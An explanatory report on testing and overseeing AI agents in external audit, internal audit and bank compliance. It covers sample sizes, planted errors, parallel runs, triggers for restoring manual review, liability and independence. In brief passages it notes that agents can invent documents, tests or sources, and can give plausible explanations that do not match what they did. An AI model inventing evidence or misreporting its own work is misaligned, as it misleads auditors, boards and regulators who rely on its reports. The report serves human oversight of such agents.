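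The FRC names four threats to auditor independence. The auditor may in effect start helping to run the company (management), or may later have to audit the results of its own advice (self-review). It may also use its technology to win more work (self-interest), or grow too close to the company's managers (familiarity). *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) presents the FRC's guidance mainly as a warning against overhyping AI to sell services. According to *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026), the guidance also applies when auditors give a company access to the technology so that managers can produce insights themselves.

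Suppose an external auditor's agent finds that managers are overriding the payment limits. If auditing standards require the auditor to report this as a deficiency to the board or audit committee, doing so does not threaten independence. Suppose the agent also notices that the company pays more for packaging than its competitors do. If the auditor then regularly advises the finance director on suppliers, an outsider could reasonably doubt the auditor's independence from management. If the auditor chooses the suppliers, it takes on a management responsibility, which the international ethics code prohibits. The IESBA, which writes the code, lists business insights from audit data among the risk areas that stakeholders raised.

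Wraight reports that auditors don't have to write a formal analysis of every insight, and that insights from work supporting the audit opinion often need no formal review. This limit is sensible because an agent might produce hundreds of insights in one audit.

### Who is liable when an agent errs?

In an external audit, the audit firm and the partner who signs the opinion answer to the regulator. When the FRC issued the March guidance, it stated that the human auditor is always accountable, even when using AI. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, told City AM that the FRC's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves (City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*). Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* reports the position more bluntly as "You can't blame it on the box", meaning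 that audit partners are accountable, not the AI's developers.

Under the enforcement procedure in force since July 1, 2026, the FRC considers whether a statutory auditor or audit firm may have broken a relevant requirement, according to Mondaq's *Financial Reporting Council Updates Its Audit Enforcement Procedure*. It can then settle the matter privately or publicly with the firm, use an accelerated procedure, or open a full investigation. In the United States, the PCAOB can penalise firms and individuals, including for failing to supervise properly.

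An agent's error does not automatically mean the firm breached auditing standards. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and a firm that designed, tested and supervised its agent well may still miss a fraud. But a firm that signs an opinion based on an agent's work without good reason to trust that work may have broken the rules on evidence, even if the opinion is correct and no reader lost anything.

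A client, or in some cases investors, can also sue the audit firm for their losses. A court would normally ask whether the firm failed in a duty it owed them and whether that failure caused the loss. The agent can't be sued or fined because it isn't a legal person. The firm may try to recover money from the software supplier, but its contract may cap that amount at far less than the loss. Deloitte itself gave the refund when its report in Australia turned out to contain invented sources.

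Inside a company, the chief audit executive answers to the board for internal audit's reports, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on the company. Compliance staff are part of management, so senior managers are ultimately responsible for their reports. On October 19, 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority likewise held financial firms responsible under its existing rules, proposed no new ones for AI, and asked for meaningful human oversight instead of a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would handle problems with them.

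Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will treat a firm that reviewed too little of an agent's work. DataSnipper, the audit software company, reports that inspections lag about a year behind practice and that most early use of generative AI was for office tasks, not audit procedures. It also says the FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026. Until regulators publish findings on real audit files, a firm that reduces human review has to rely on its own records to show that the decision was reasonable at the time.

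## How much testing would justify less human review?

To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 5% of its conclusions seriously wrong, a firm has to check at least 59 randomly chosen conclusions and find no serious error. For a limit of 1%, it has to check 299. One auditor could do either check in a week or two. But these numbers depend on assumptions that often don't hold in audit work, and a firm can learn little from them about the exceptions an agent misses.

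No regulator or professional body appears to have set a pass mark for audit agents, and the FRC gives no sample sizes. The procedure proposed below combines the FRC's advice on certifying tools with ordinary sampling statistics. No one has adopted it as a standard, and each firm would have to choose its own limits.

### Fix the agent and its use

A test measures one version of an agent doing one job. Before testing, the firm should record the model and its version, the prompts, the effort setting, the tools the agent can call and the sources it can search, because small changes to these can greatly affect the results. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate ranged from 24% to 71% depending on the effort setting alone.

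If a supplier hosts the model, the firm should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep the version fixed or at least give notice of changes. Otherwise the firm may end up using a different model from the one it tested.

The firm should define the use just as precisely. "Testing payments" is too broad, but a firm can test an agent on "checking whether someone with authority approved each supplier payment at our UK companies, using the approval log, the mailbox and the staff list". The FRC notes that broad definitions mean fewer certifications, but each one may take more work. A broad use also makes it harder to find test cases that represent everything the agent will handle.

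### Decide which errors are serious

A serious error is one that could change what a reader concludes or does. Wrongly passing payment 19, where the deputy's authority had expired, is a serious error, while citing the right letter but mistyping its file number is a minor one. Reporting the wrong cause of a problem is also serious, because the company may spend money fixing a control that already works. An invented document or test should always count as serious, even if the conclusion is right, because readers can no longer trust the rest of the workpaper.

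The firm has to settle these definitions before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent four months building an agent will be inclined to call its errors minor.

The firm then needs separate limits for false findings and misses. Managers usually dispute a false finding, so it tends to come to light, but nobody complains about an exception the agent missed. For the payments test, the firm might accept that 5% of reported exceptions are false and that the agent misses 5% of real ones, but lower the limit on misses to 1% for payments above £50,000.

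A firm could set the limit on missed exceptions by giving the same test cases to its current auditors and reviewers. The FRC's hypothetical firm does something similar when it compares its contract-selection tool with other ways of choosing a sample. If auditors and their reviewers together miss 10% of the exceptions, requiring the agent to miss no more than 1% could keep a worse procedure in use.

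### Work out the sample size

If an agent gets a share *p* of its conclusions wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conclusions are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that 59 conclusions are all correct is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A firm that checks 59 randomly chosen conclusions and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%.

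Solving the same expression for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so 100 clean cases support a limit of about 3%. If the test turns up an error, the firm needs more cases to support the same limit:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed for a 10% limit | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
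|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The smallest test is often a bad choice because it rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 cases without an error. If the firm instead tests 124 cases and allows up to two errors, that agent has an 87% chance of passing, while an agent with a 5% error rate still has less than a 5% chance.

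The firm must choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to test 59 cases, finds one error and then extends the test to 93. An agent with a 5% error rate can now pass with either no errors in 59 cases or one in 93, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the firm got it by adjusting the prompt and trying again. If a firm tests ten versions of an agent, all with a 5% error rate, on 59 new cases each, there is a 39% chance that at least one version makes no errors. If it reuses the same cases, the developers may also end up with a prompt that works mainly on those cases. The firm should keep a final set of cases that the developers never see, and use it once.

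At ten minutes per payment, working out the right answers by hand takes about 10 hours for 59 payments and 50 hours for 299. Both are much less than the 400 hours needed to trace every conclusion in a test of 6,000 payments. The difference shrinks if the supplier changes the model every two months and the firm has to repeat the test each time.

These limits apply to single conclusions, while the audit committee receives whole reports. If each of 40 conclusions has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others, about a third of reports will contain at least one serious error. To support the claim that 95% of reports contain none, the firm would have to check 59 complete reports, or 2,360 conclusions, and find no serious errors.

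### When the numbers don't hold

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the agent's future work, but firms often have good reasons to choose them differently. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which examined how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools, reports that some may run pilots on lower-risk audits before a wider release. This limits the harm from a bad tool, but it may also make the tool look better than it is.

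Even a properly random sample can contain too few difficult payments to reveal a weakness. In the earlier example, about one payment in ten was difficult, so a random sample of 59 would contain only about six. If the agent gets all six right, its error rate on difficult payments could still be as high as 39%. A firm that wants a 5% limit for difficult payments has to test 59 of them.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Payments from the same subsidiary share a policy, a filing system and often a few approvers, so a mistake on one may recur on others. Suppose a firm tests 300 payments, 30 from each of ten subsidiaries, and errors within a subsidiary have a correlation of 0.1. They provide about as much information as 77 independent payments (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.1). If the test finds no errors, it supports an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate, rather than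 1%. For the same reason, several AI checkers with correlated errors provide less assurance than the same number of independent checkers.

A firm can't estimate this correlation from a test in which the agent made no errors. It has to assume a value, perhaps based on earlier failures, or treat each subsidiary as one case. If the agent reads the approval policy once and applies it to every payment, the whole run is arguably one case, because a single misreading would affect all of it.

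The test also needs someone who knows the right answers. If the person marking it notices only half of the agent's errors, 59 apparently clean cases support a 10% limit on the error rate, and the firm would need 119 to support 5%. People who trace an agent's citations miss many errors, so the markers should work from the original records without seeing the agent's answer.

Finally, the work has to stay similar to the work the agent was tested on. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% when the firm tests it. The company then buys a subsidiary that accounts for 5% of its payments and records approvals with stamps, and the agent misreads 40% of the stamps. The overall error rate almost triples, to about 3%, although the agent has not changed. Statisticians call such changes in the incoming data "drift". An external auditor faces the same risk with every unusual client. A larger original sample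 would not have helped, because it could not have included that client's payments.

### The exceptions nobody sees

A low overall error rate can hide a high miss rate when exceptions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 payments lack valid approval, and an agent reports 18 of them and passes the other 982 payments. It is right about 99.8% of the payments but misses two of the 20 exceptions, or 10%. An agent that passed every payment would be right about 98% of them and miss every exception.

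Suppose a reviewer opens 59 of the 982 passed payments at random. The reviewer will find neither bad payment if both are among the 923 left unopened. The chance of that is (923/982) × (922/981), or 88%, so the review has only about a 12% chance of finding at least one of them.

Checking more of the passed payments raises the chance of finding a miss only slowly. The reviewer would have to open 288 payments for a 50% chance of finding at least one miss, and 763 for a 95% chance. Those 763 would be more than three-quarters of the passed payments, so the firm might as well check them all.

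A clean sample of passes is also weak evidence about the miss rate. After checking 59 of the 982 passes and finding nothing wrong, the reviewer can't rule out that as many as 47 of the 982 are wrong. In that case, the agent would have found 18 of 65 exceptions and missed 72%. The firm could still truthfully report that its random review found no errors.

False findings are much easier to measure. A reviewer can trace all 18 reported exceptions in just over an hour, at four minutes each. Even if all 18 are real, the rate of false findings could still be as high as about 15%, but the firm can combine results from several reports to estimate it more precisely.

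### Plant errors and see what the agent finds

To measure how often the agent misses exceptions, the firm needs many exceptions whose locations it already knows. It can get them by planting errors in a copy of real records. If the agent finds all 59 planted exceptions, its miss rate for exceptions of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence. If it finds 18 out of 20, the miss rate could be as high as 28%.

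For the payments test, someone could copy the records from a past period and then:

- delete an approval from the log
- move the end of a delegation to the day before the approval
- replace the approver with someone who had already left the company
- split one large order into three invoices, each below the manager's limit
- add a second letter that cancels the first.

Each planted error has to look natural. If the tester removes an approval from the log but leaves an email that mentions it, the agent may react to the contradiction and get credit for finding an exception it would otherwise have missed. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. A batch in which half the payments are bad is unrealistic and may put a human reviewer on guard. If 2% of payments are affected, a test with 59 planted exceptions needs a file of about 2,950 payments.

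A pooled result can mislead here too. If a firm plants ten exceptions of each of six kinds and the agent finds all 60, the miss rate for any one kind could still be 26%. The firm should plant the most examples of the kinds that would do the most harm.

The main weakness of seeded errors is that people plant the errors they can think of. If the developers thought of cancelled letters when they wrote the prompt, a test full of cancelled letters will overstate the agent's accuracy. Someone who did not build the agent should therefore design the test and include real exceptions from past audits, especially those found late. A 5% miss rate on planted errors does not imply a 5% miss rate on fraud, because a dishonest manager will try something the test designer didn't expect.

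Some test cases should have no clear answer. For example, a letter might authorise a deputy to approve invoices "until the division head returns", while the records give two different dates for the return. If the deputy approved a payment between those dates, the agent should refer it to a person. If the agent passes the payment instead, the firm should count that as an error even if the payment later turns out to be fine, because the agent guessed. To support a claim that the agent refers at least 95% of such cases, the firm again needs to test 59 of them with no failures.

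The firm also has to count needless referrals, since an agent could avoid nearly all errors by referring everything to people. If it refers 10% of 6,000 payments, people have to settle 600 cases, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each.

Some cases are worth running more than once. An agent that gets a case right 90% of the time will probably pass a single attempt, but has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row. The firm usually learns more from new cases than from repeats, so it makes sense to repeat only the difficult ones.

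### Run the agent alongside people

Testing with planted errors shows whether an agent finds known problems, but not how well it handles a real quarter-end. The next step is to have people and the agent do the same live test separately, as KPMG did in Project Exponential, and to issue only the people's report. An independent reviewer should then settle every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent.

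A parallel run can also give a rough estimate of how many exceptions both the people and the agent missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if people find 16 exceptions, the agent finds 18 and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 16 × 18 / 15, or 19.2. Together they found 19, so the estimate suggests that they missed very few.

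In the example with 20 bad payments, one is in fact missing. The method assumes that people and the agent miss exceptions independently, but both are likely to miss the best-hidden ones, so the estimate is usually too low. It's still useful as a warning, because if the two lists barely overlap, both are probably missing a lot.

The parallel run should last long enough to include the periods when the work changes, such as the year-end. It should also include some of the clients or subsidiaries with the worst records. If the firm leaves them out of the run, it should also exclude them from the approved use.

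### Move to sampled review

If the agent stays within its limits in both tests, the firm can stop checking every conclusion. It should still trace every reported exception and settle every case the agent refers. A reviewer should also test a random selection of conclusions using the original records. Each month, the firm should run the agent on a copy of that month's data with new planted exceptions. Using a copy keeps the planted exceptions out of real reports.

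A reviewer who looks at the riskiest items still needs a random sample. A sample chosen only for risk can find more errors, but it can't show how often the agent errs overall. The FRC combines the two approaches in its own inspections. Its selections at the six largest firms included a sample of lower-risk audits, to give a more representative picture of each firm's work, and it found no significant difference in quality between these and the higher-risk audits (FRC, *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*).

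A larger monthly sample helps a reviewer notice problems sooner. Suppose the agent's error rate rises to 5%. A reviewer who tests 20 random conclusions a month, and recognises every error, has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. With ten a month, reaching 95% takes six months. Testing 20 conclusions takes about three hours and 20 minutes, so a firm that would be embarrassed by three months of bad reports could reasonably test more.

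Twenty planted exceptions a month provide a similar check on misses. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the agent has an 88% chance of missing at least one of the 20 in a given month.

### Why not test it once and trust it?

Auditors trust some automated controls for years after a single round of tests. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard on auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, calls this benchmarking. For example, an auditor might test whether a payment system blocks any invoice above the approver's limit and use the result as a baseline. The next year, the auditor may conclude without repeating those tests that the control still works.

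This is allowed only if the company has effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor keeps testing those controls. The auditor must also verify that the block hasn't changed since the baseline.

The reasoning is that a fully automated control works the same way every time, as long as its code and limits don't change. If it blocked an invoice for £10,001 last year, it will block one this year. A few well-chosen tests can therefore cover thousands of payments. The standard covers the audited company's controls, not the auditor's own software, but the same reasoning would apply to a simple script that an auditor uses to compare dates.

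Even for ordinary software, the exemption isn't permanent. The PCAOB warns that a control may depend on other data, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. A control may also fail when an assumption behind it stops being true, for example if it was designed for positive amounts and someone starts posting credits. The auditor therefore has to establish a new baseline from time to time. The standard sets no interval, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) writes that three years is generally considered appropriate. It adds that auditors typically can't use the method in high-risk areas such as revenue.

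An audit agent fails several of these conditions. It can give different answers to the same question, as the best model's mixed results on 19 of the 45 tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* showed. Lowering the randomness in the model's settings makes its answers more consistent, but nobody can point to the rule it follows, which is the bigger problem. Code that rejects a delegation ending on 13 March will also reject one ending on 14 March, but a model that reads one letter correctly may misread the next because the date is in a footnote.

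It's also harder to verify that an agent hasn't changed. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify. Customers can't modify a model that runs on a supplier's computers either, but the supplier can replace it overnight. The customer may have no equivalent of the report of program dates that auditors use to confirm that nothing has changed.

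However, an agent also contains ordinary code, which needs less repeated testing than the model. If a script compares the names, dates and amounts for the 36 easy payments in the original sample, the firm can test the script once, control changes to it and focus its ongoing tests on the letters and emails that the model reads. Moving work from the model into code may reduce the need for human review more than running another thousand tests on the model.

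### What firms measure now

The FRC's review of the largest UK audit firms, published in June 2025, covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. In 2024 all six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result, but none formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. After release, the firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the most common tools, typically to manage licences, and only one reported usage against targets.

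Retesting was also informal. The firms usually recertified a tool when it changed, but generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when a change required recertification. Two firms asked these people to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years. A three-year interval may be reasonable for a stable script, but it's far too long for an agent whose model could change several times in that period.

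The certification records had gaps too. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in their certification templates, though others explained them in training material. Some older tools had never been formally certified. The firms generally didn't monitor whether teams used only authorised, current versions. They relied instead on controlling what staff could download and on removing old versions.

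The review behind this finding covered automated tools in general, most of which were probably conventional data analysis. Press reports have made the finding sound more specific, with Raconteur, a business magazine, presenting it as a failure to monitor the impact of AI. The firms answered the FRC's questions in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI only for things like chatbots, not for gathering audit evidence. The finding shows that they had no established way of measuring a tool's effect on quality just before they began to introduce audit agents, but it doesn't show that they were running such agents unmonitored in 2025.

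Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics told Raconteur it was unclear whether companies could ever prove that an AI tool detects everything regulators expect it to. No test can prove this about an AI tool or a human auditor. But a firm can show that its agent finds at least 95% of expired delegations in records like its own, and regulators would learn much more from that figure than from a count of licences.

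The latest evidence shows more use of AI but still doesn't include error rates. In July 2026 the FRC reported that some firms had begun using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, and said firms needed robust certification and monitoring to keep pace. In the audits its inspectors examined over the past year, they saw only limited use of generative AI and more use of other AI techniques, such as scoring transactions for risk and matching evidence automatically. The FRC also announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits, and said it would publish examples of good practice.

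Such a review would be most useful if it published how many errors firms planted when testing their agents, how many the agents missed, and what the firms did next. Without those figures, a firm can't tell whether a 5% miss rate is good or bad compared with its competitors' rates.

### When to restore manual review

A firm should decide in advance what will make it go back to checking every conclusion, because people who depend on the agent's speed will be inclined to treat an error as a one-off.

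Restoring manual review after any serious error is too strict a rule. Suppose 1% of an agent's conclusions contain a serious error, well within a 5% limit, and a reviewer tests 20 random conclusions a month. Over a year, the reviewer has a 91% chance of finding at least one serious error. The firm would keep restoring manual review for a good agent and would soon start to ignore the rule.

A better rule is to restore human review after two serious errors among the last 60 randomly selected conclusions. In any three-month period, this rule would wrongly restore review for an agent with a 1% error rate about 12% of the time. It would restore review 81% of the time for an agent with a 5% error rate and 99% of the time for one with a 10% error rate. After a single error, the firm can check every conclusion in the affected report and look for the cause.

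Other events justify an immediate return to manual review, because they suggest that the old test results no longer apply:

| What happens | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt, effort setting, tools or data sources change | Reviews every conclusion until the new version passes on fresh cases |
| The agent invents a document, a quotation or a test | Stops using the agent and reopens the reports it has produced since the last clean check |
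| The agent misses more planted exceptions than the limit allows | Restores manual review for that kind of exception, or for everything if the cause is unclear |
| A new client or subsidiary keeps its records differently | Reviews that client's results in full and adds its records to the test set |
| The rate of exceptions or referrals changes sharply | Reviews the current report in full and finds out whether the company or the agent has changed |
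| Part of the agent's log is missing | Repeats the affected work or checks it by hand |

The retest can be smaller after a small change. If the firm only rewords the heading of a workpaper, rerunning the old test cases may be enough to show that nothing else has changed. A new model needs the full test, including the parallel run if the work is high-risk, because a model that appears better can still do worse on the firm's own delegation letters.

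The rate of exceptions is worth tracking because collecting it takes no extra work. If the agent has reported exceptions in 2% of payments for a year and the rate drops to 0.3% in the week after an update, either managers have suddenly become more careful or the agent is missing exceptions. The firm should find out which before the next report goes to the audit committee.

Restoring manual review protects only future reports. If the supplier's model update on June 3 introduced an error that the firm discovered on August 20, every report in between may contain it. The firm has to recheck those reports and tell their readers about anything it corrects. It can do this only if it has kept the agent's logs and recorded which version produced each report.

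The firm also needs enough people to do the work. Tracing all 6,000 conclusions would take 400 hours. An internal audit department that has cut its staff because of the agent can't do that in a week. Its realistic fallback is the old test of 40 payments, which one auditor can do by hand in less than a day. The department would then have to tell the audit committee that it tested 40 payments this time instead of 6,000.

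## Should compliance teams and internal audit follow different rules?

Compliance teams can reasonably leave more of an agent's routine results unchecked than internal auditors can. Compliance teams repeat the same tests every day or month and mostly report to managers who can investigate further, and internal audit may later examine the teams' work. Internal audit reports to the board, which usually has nobody else inside the company to check the report. But the consequences of an error matter too, since a compliance agent that wrongly closes a money-laundering alert can do far more harm than an internal audit agent that mismatches an invoice.

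### Compliance agents in banks

Most of the documented uses are in banking, where compliance teams sort through many alerts about suspicious transactions. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents that check customers' identities, monitor transactions and handle sanctions or fraud investigations "from alert to case closure". The compliance software company 360factors also lists testing controls and sorting through regulatory changes as uses.

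In May 2026 the banking technology company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic announced an agent for money-laundering alerts, according to *AI Agents in Bank Compliance*, a blog post by the software vendor Joinble. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were among the first users. The agent gathers the account history, compares the transactions with known laundering patterns and drafts the report to the authorities, reportedly in minutes instead of hours or days. Investigators review the cases it ranks as riskiest, so a bank needs to know how often the agent ranks a serious case too low.

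Hawk, which sells anti-money-laundering software, has published results for its own agent. The financial technology company Alviere ran the agent on alerts that its analysts had already decided. The agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed as a true positive and closed 98% of those they had dismissed.

This is a sensible test, but its strength depends on the number of true positives. If there were 30, the agent's miss rate could still be almost 10%. The analysts' decisions also served as the answer key, so an alert that both they and the agent wrongly dismissed would count as a success. The agent flagged some additional alerts as potentially suspicious, and an independent investigator should review those first, because the analysts may have missed them.

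The best independent figures are for a narrower task, checking customers' names and addresses against sanctions lists. Banks often do this with fuzzy matching, software that scores how alike two spellings are. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching and raised detection rates by 11%, on average. Smaller models did about as well, which would make large-scale screening cheaper. But matching a name is only the start of an investigation. No bank or supervisor appears to have published a miss rate for an agent that closes real alerts.

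### When can compliance check less?

The best argument for lighter review in compliance is that monitoring is repeated. Suppose a manager overrides the payment limits five times in a month, and a monitoring agent misses 30% of overrides. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is about 0.2%. Compliance would probably learn that the control is failing, even if the agent missed one or two overrides. Internal audit, however, may not test the same control again for a year or more.

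Repetition doesn't help if the agent misses all five overrides for the same reason, such as an out-of-date staff list. It also doesn't help when later tests depend on the agent's answer. If an agent wrongly decides that a new regulation doesn't affect the company's policy, every later check against that policy will repeat the mistake.

The volume of work is another reason to check less. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month and should report 300 of them to the authorities. An agent that closed 98% of the false alarms and missed 2% of the real cases would leave people 488 alerts to investigate. At 20 minutes each, the work would fall from about 3,300 hours to 163.

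But of the 9,512 alerts the agent would close each month, it would also close six wrongly. A reviewer who opened 100 of the closed alerts at random would have about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

Internal audit is unlikely to find them either. A random sample of 60 alerts closed over a year would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 72 missed ones. Internal auditors examine whether the process works, and they can't act as a second team of analysts. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, similarly says that internal auditors generally evaluate whether a bank manages its models rigorously, without repeating the validation.

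Internal audit, the third line, is a good reason for lighter review in compliance only if it tests the agent itself, for example with planted alerts. KPMG, which sells such audits, also advises internal auditors to test AI systems directly instead of relying on the policies that govern them.

A bank that misses an alert can also break the law, because US banks have to report suspicious transactions. The regulators' guidance leaves compliance teams free to choose their approach but gives them little protection. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, and it replaces a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

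The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that general risk management expectations still apply to agents. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents. A rule that the FDIC and other US regulators proposed in 2026 would require banks to maintain effective anti-money-laundering programmes that give law enforcement useful information. A bank would struggle to show that its programme is effective without knowing its agent's miss rate.

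KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* reports that senior executives want faster progress with agents, while compliance teams are more cautious. Their caution is reasonable, since they may have to explain any missed alerts. But reading every alert by hand is a poor use of their time, and tired analysts miss things too.

A better compromise is for people to decide every alert that involves sanctions, a customer the bank has reported before, or a kind of case that was rare in testing. The agent could close the others once it has passed tests on similar alerts. The bank should set its own threshold for closing an alert. Chartis' *The third era of alert adjudication* warns that vendors' standard thresholds may not match a bank's policies or the risks it is willing to take.

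### What does the board get from internal audit?

A board pays for internal audit because it can't rely on managers to report their own failures. It expects independence from those managers, good judgement about what went wrong and how much it matters, and someone it can question.

Independence depends mainly on who controls the work. The IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605 IIA Perspective and Recommendations* quotes the principle that the chief audit executive must report directly to the board and work "without interference". An agent has no salary or promotion for a finance director to threaten, so in one respect it may be harder to pressure than a junior auditor, but its work is only as independent as the people who control its prompts, data and settings. If internal audit controls all of these, using an agent does not have to make the report less independent.

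Judgement about causes is harder to automate. In the payments test, an agent could list possible causes, search earlier audits for similar problems and submit an invoice for £10,001 in a test system to see whether the system blocks it. But managers may be overriding the limits because the finance director takes a week to approve urgent orders, and there may be no written record of this. An auditor can find this out by talking to staff.

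The severity of a finding depends on the company as well as the evidence. Three bad approvals may be a minor problem if another team checks every supplier, but a serious one if the managers who gave them can also add suppliers to the system. An agent can suggest a rating, but someone who knows how much risk the board will accept should make the final decision.

PwC's *The new internal audit* (2026) describes an audit that "scopes itself". An agent notices a pattern, tests the evidence and brings the chief audit executive a potential finding that the team hadn't thought to look for. A person still judges the finding, and the company may discover problems it would otherwise have missed. But the agent also decides what to leave out, so the chief audit executive should approve the plan and see which areas the agent considered and dropped.

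If the audit committee asks why payment 19 failed, the log and the delegation letter are better evidence than the agent's explanation. The agent might give a good answer, but a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened during the test. The committee may also want to know whether a manager delayed access to the files, or whether the auditor would have investigated further with more time. A person who signed the report without opening the evidence couldn't answer these questions well either. At a minimum, the chief audit executive or a colleague should be able to defend every significant finding from the evidence without asking the agent.

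Internal audit can automate most evidence gathering, matching and drafting without weakening the assurance it gives the board. The software company Wolters Kluwer proposes a similar division of work for audit firms in *How agent assisted steps stay under auditor control* (2026). Under its proposal, agents assemble evidence and draft documents but never have authority to sign off. Auditors decide whether the evidence is sufficient and approve the results.

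The company's design also pauses the agent until an auditor confirms the figures it has taken from a document. That is practical for 40 payments, but for 6,000 it would bring back much of the manual work. Internal audit should save these pauses for the plan, the doubtful cases and the findings.

### When both lines fail together

A company can save money by using one agent platform for both compliance and internal audit, but it may lose much of the benefit of having two separate teams. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, because one fault can affect several at once. Its guidance doesn't cover agents, but the same reasoning applies to them.

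If the compliance and internal audit agents both work from the same misread approval limit, both will pass payment 7. The audit committee then sees two clean reports that appear to confirm each other, so it has less reason to ask questions than if it had seen only one.

Using another supplier's model for internal audit may help, although leading models share many errors. It also requires another licence, another security review and more tests each time either model changes. Before paying for it, the company should test both models on planted errors and count how many both miss.

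Giving internal audit separate inputs is often cheaper. Internal audit can read the original policy and reconcile the payment list with the bank's records instead of relying on compliance's files. An auditor should also redo some tests by hand, which takes a few hours a month.

An agent may also test a control it helped to design. Suppose the finance team uses an agent to design a block on invoices above the approver's limit, and internal audit uses the same agent to test it. When designing the block, the agent overlooked that a manager can split a large order into several invoices below the limit. It overlooks this again in testing and reports that the block works every time. The IIA has a rule against giving assurance on one's own recent work, and companies should apply it to agents.

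To do that, a company has to record which agents helped design each control. An auditor who had no part in the design should then write the test plan, starting from what could go wrong rather than the control's description. This might take a few hours per control, far less than rechecking all the payments.

The most serious problem arises when management controls internal audit's agent. The IT department, which is part of management, may run the platform. A finance director could limit which mailboxes the agent searches, raise the amount below which it ignores exceptions, or lower its effort setting. Any of these changes could cause the agent to miss more exceptions, even if the director had no bad intentions.

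The chief audit executive should control the agent's prompts, thresholds and model version, and be notified automatically of any change. The agent should read records directly from the payment system and the bank, without permission to alter them. Auditors can check its access by confirming that it finds a known document in every folder it is supposed to search.

These safeguards require technical staff, whom a small internal audit department may not have. They also create an account that can read much of the company's data, which would be an attractive target for hackers. A small department might do better to limit the agent to a few tests whose data an auditor can reconcile by hand.

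### Can external auditors rely on the results?

External auditors may use internal audit's work to reduce their own testing. The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) allows this only if internal audit is sufficiently objective and competent and follows a systematic approach that includes quality control. Even a high level of competence can't make up for a lack of objectivity. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's excellent test scores wouldn't make up for management's control of its data.

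External auditors must evaluate whether internal audit properly supervised, reviewed and documented its work, and must redo some of it. They can use tests of controls and other work that needs little judgement, but must do more themselves as the judgement required or the risk of a material error increases. They must also make all the significant judgements in the audit.

The US rule, AS 2605 in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, is similar. External auditors consider how internal audit supervises and reviews its work, and whether the workpapers contain evidence of this. They should test some of the work, using the same items or similar ones. For the payments test, they could reopen some of the original 40 payments or choose new ones from the other 5,960. For some low-risk items, internal audit's work may make further direct testing unnecessary. Where the amounts are material and the risk or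 subjectivity is high, internal audit's work is never enough by itself.

Unreviewed work by an agent would probably fail these conditions, because the file would contain no evidence of review. External auditors could still treat the agent as one of the company's own controls, which is how the IAASB classifies similar procedures that lack quality control. But they would have to test whether it works before relying on it.

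Sampled review is more likely to be acceptable. Neither standard requires internal auditors to recheck every item, and external auditors use samples themselves. Internal audit should record which conclusions a person checked, what errors that person found and how the agent performed on planted errors.

Compliance teams have less to lose than internal audit from skipping manual review of an agent's results. Under ISA 610, external auditors ordinarily can't use work as internal audit work if the people responsible for it have management duties, whatever their department is called. External auditors would usually treat a compliance agent as a control whether or not people reviewed all its results, although weak review could still make the control less reliable.

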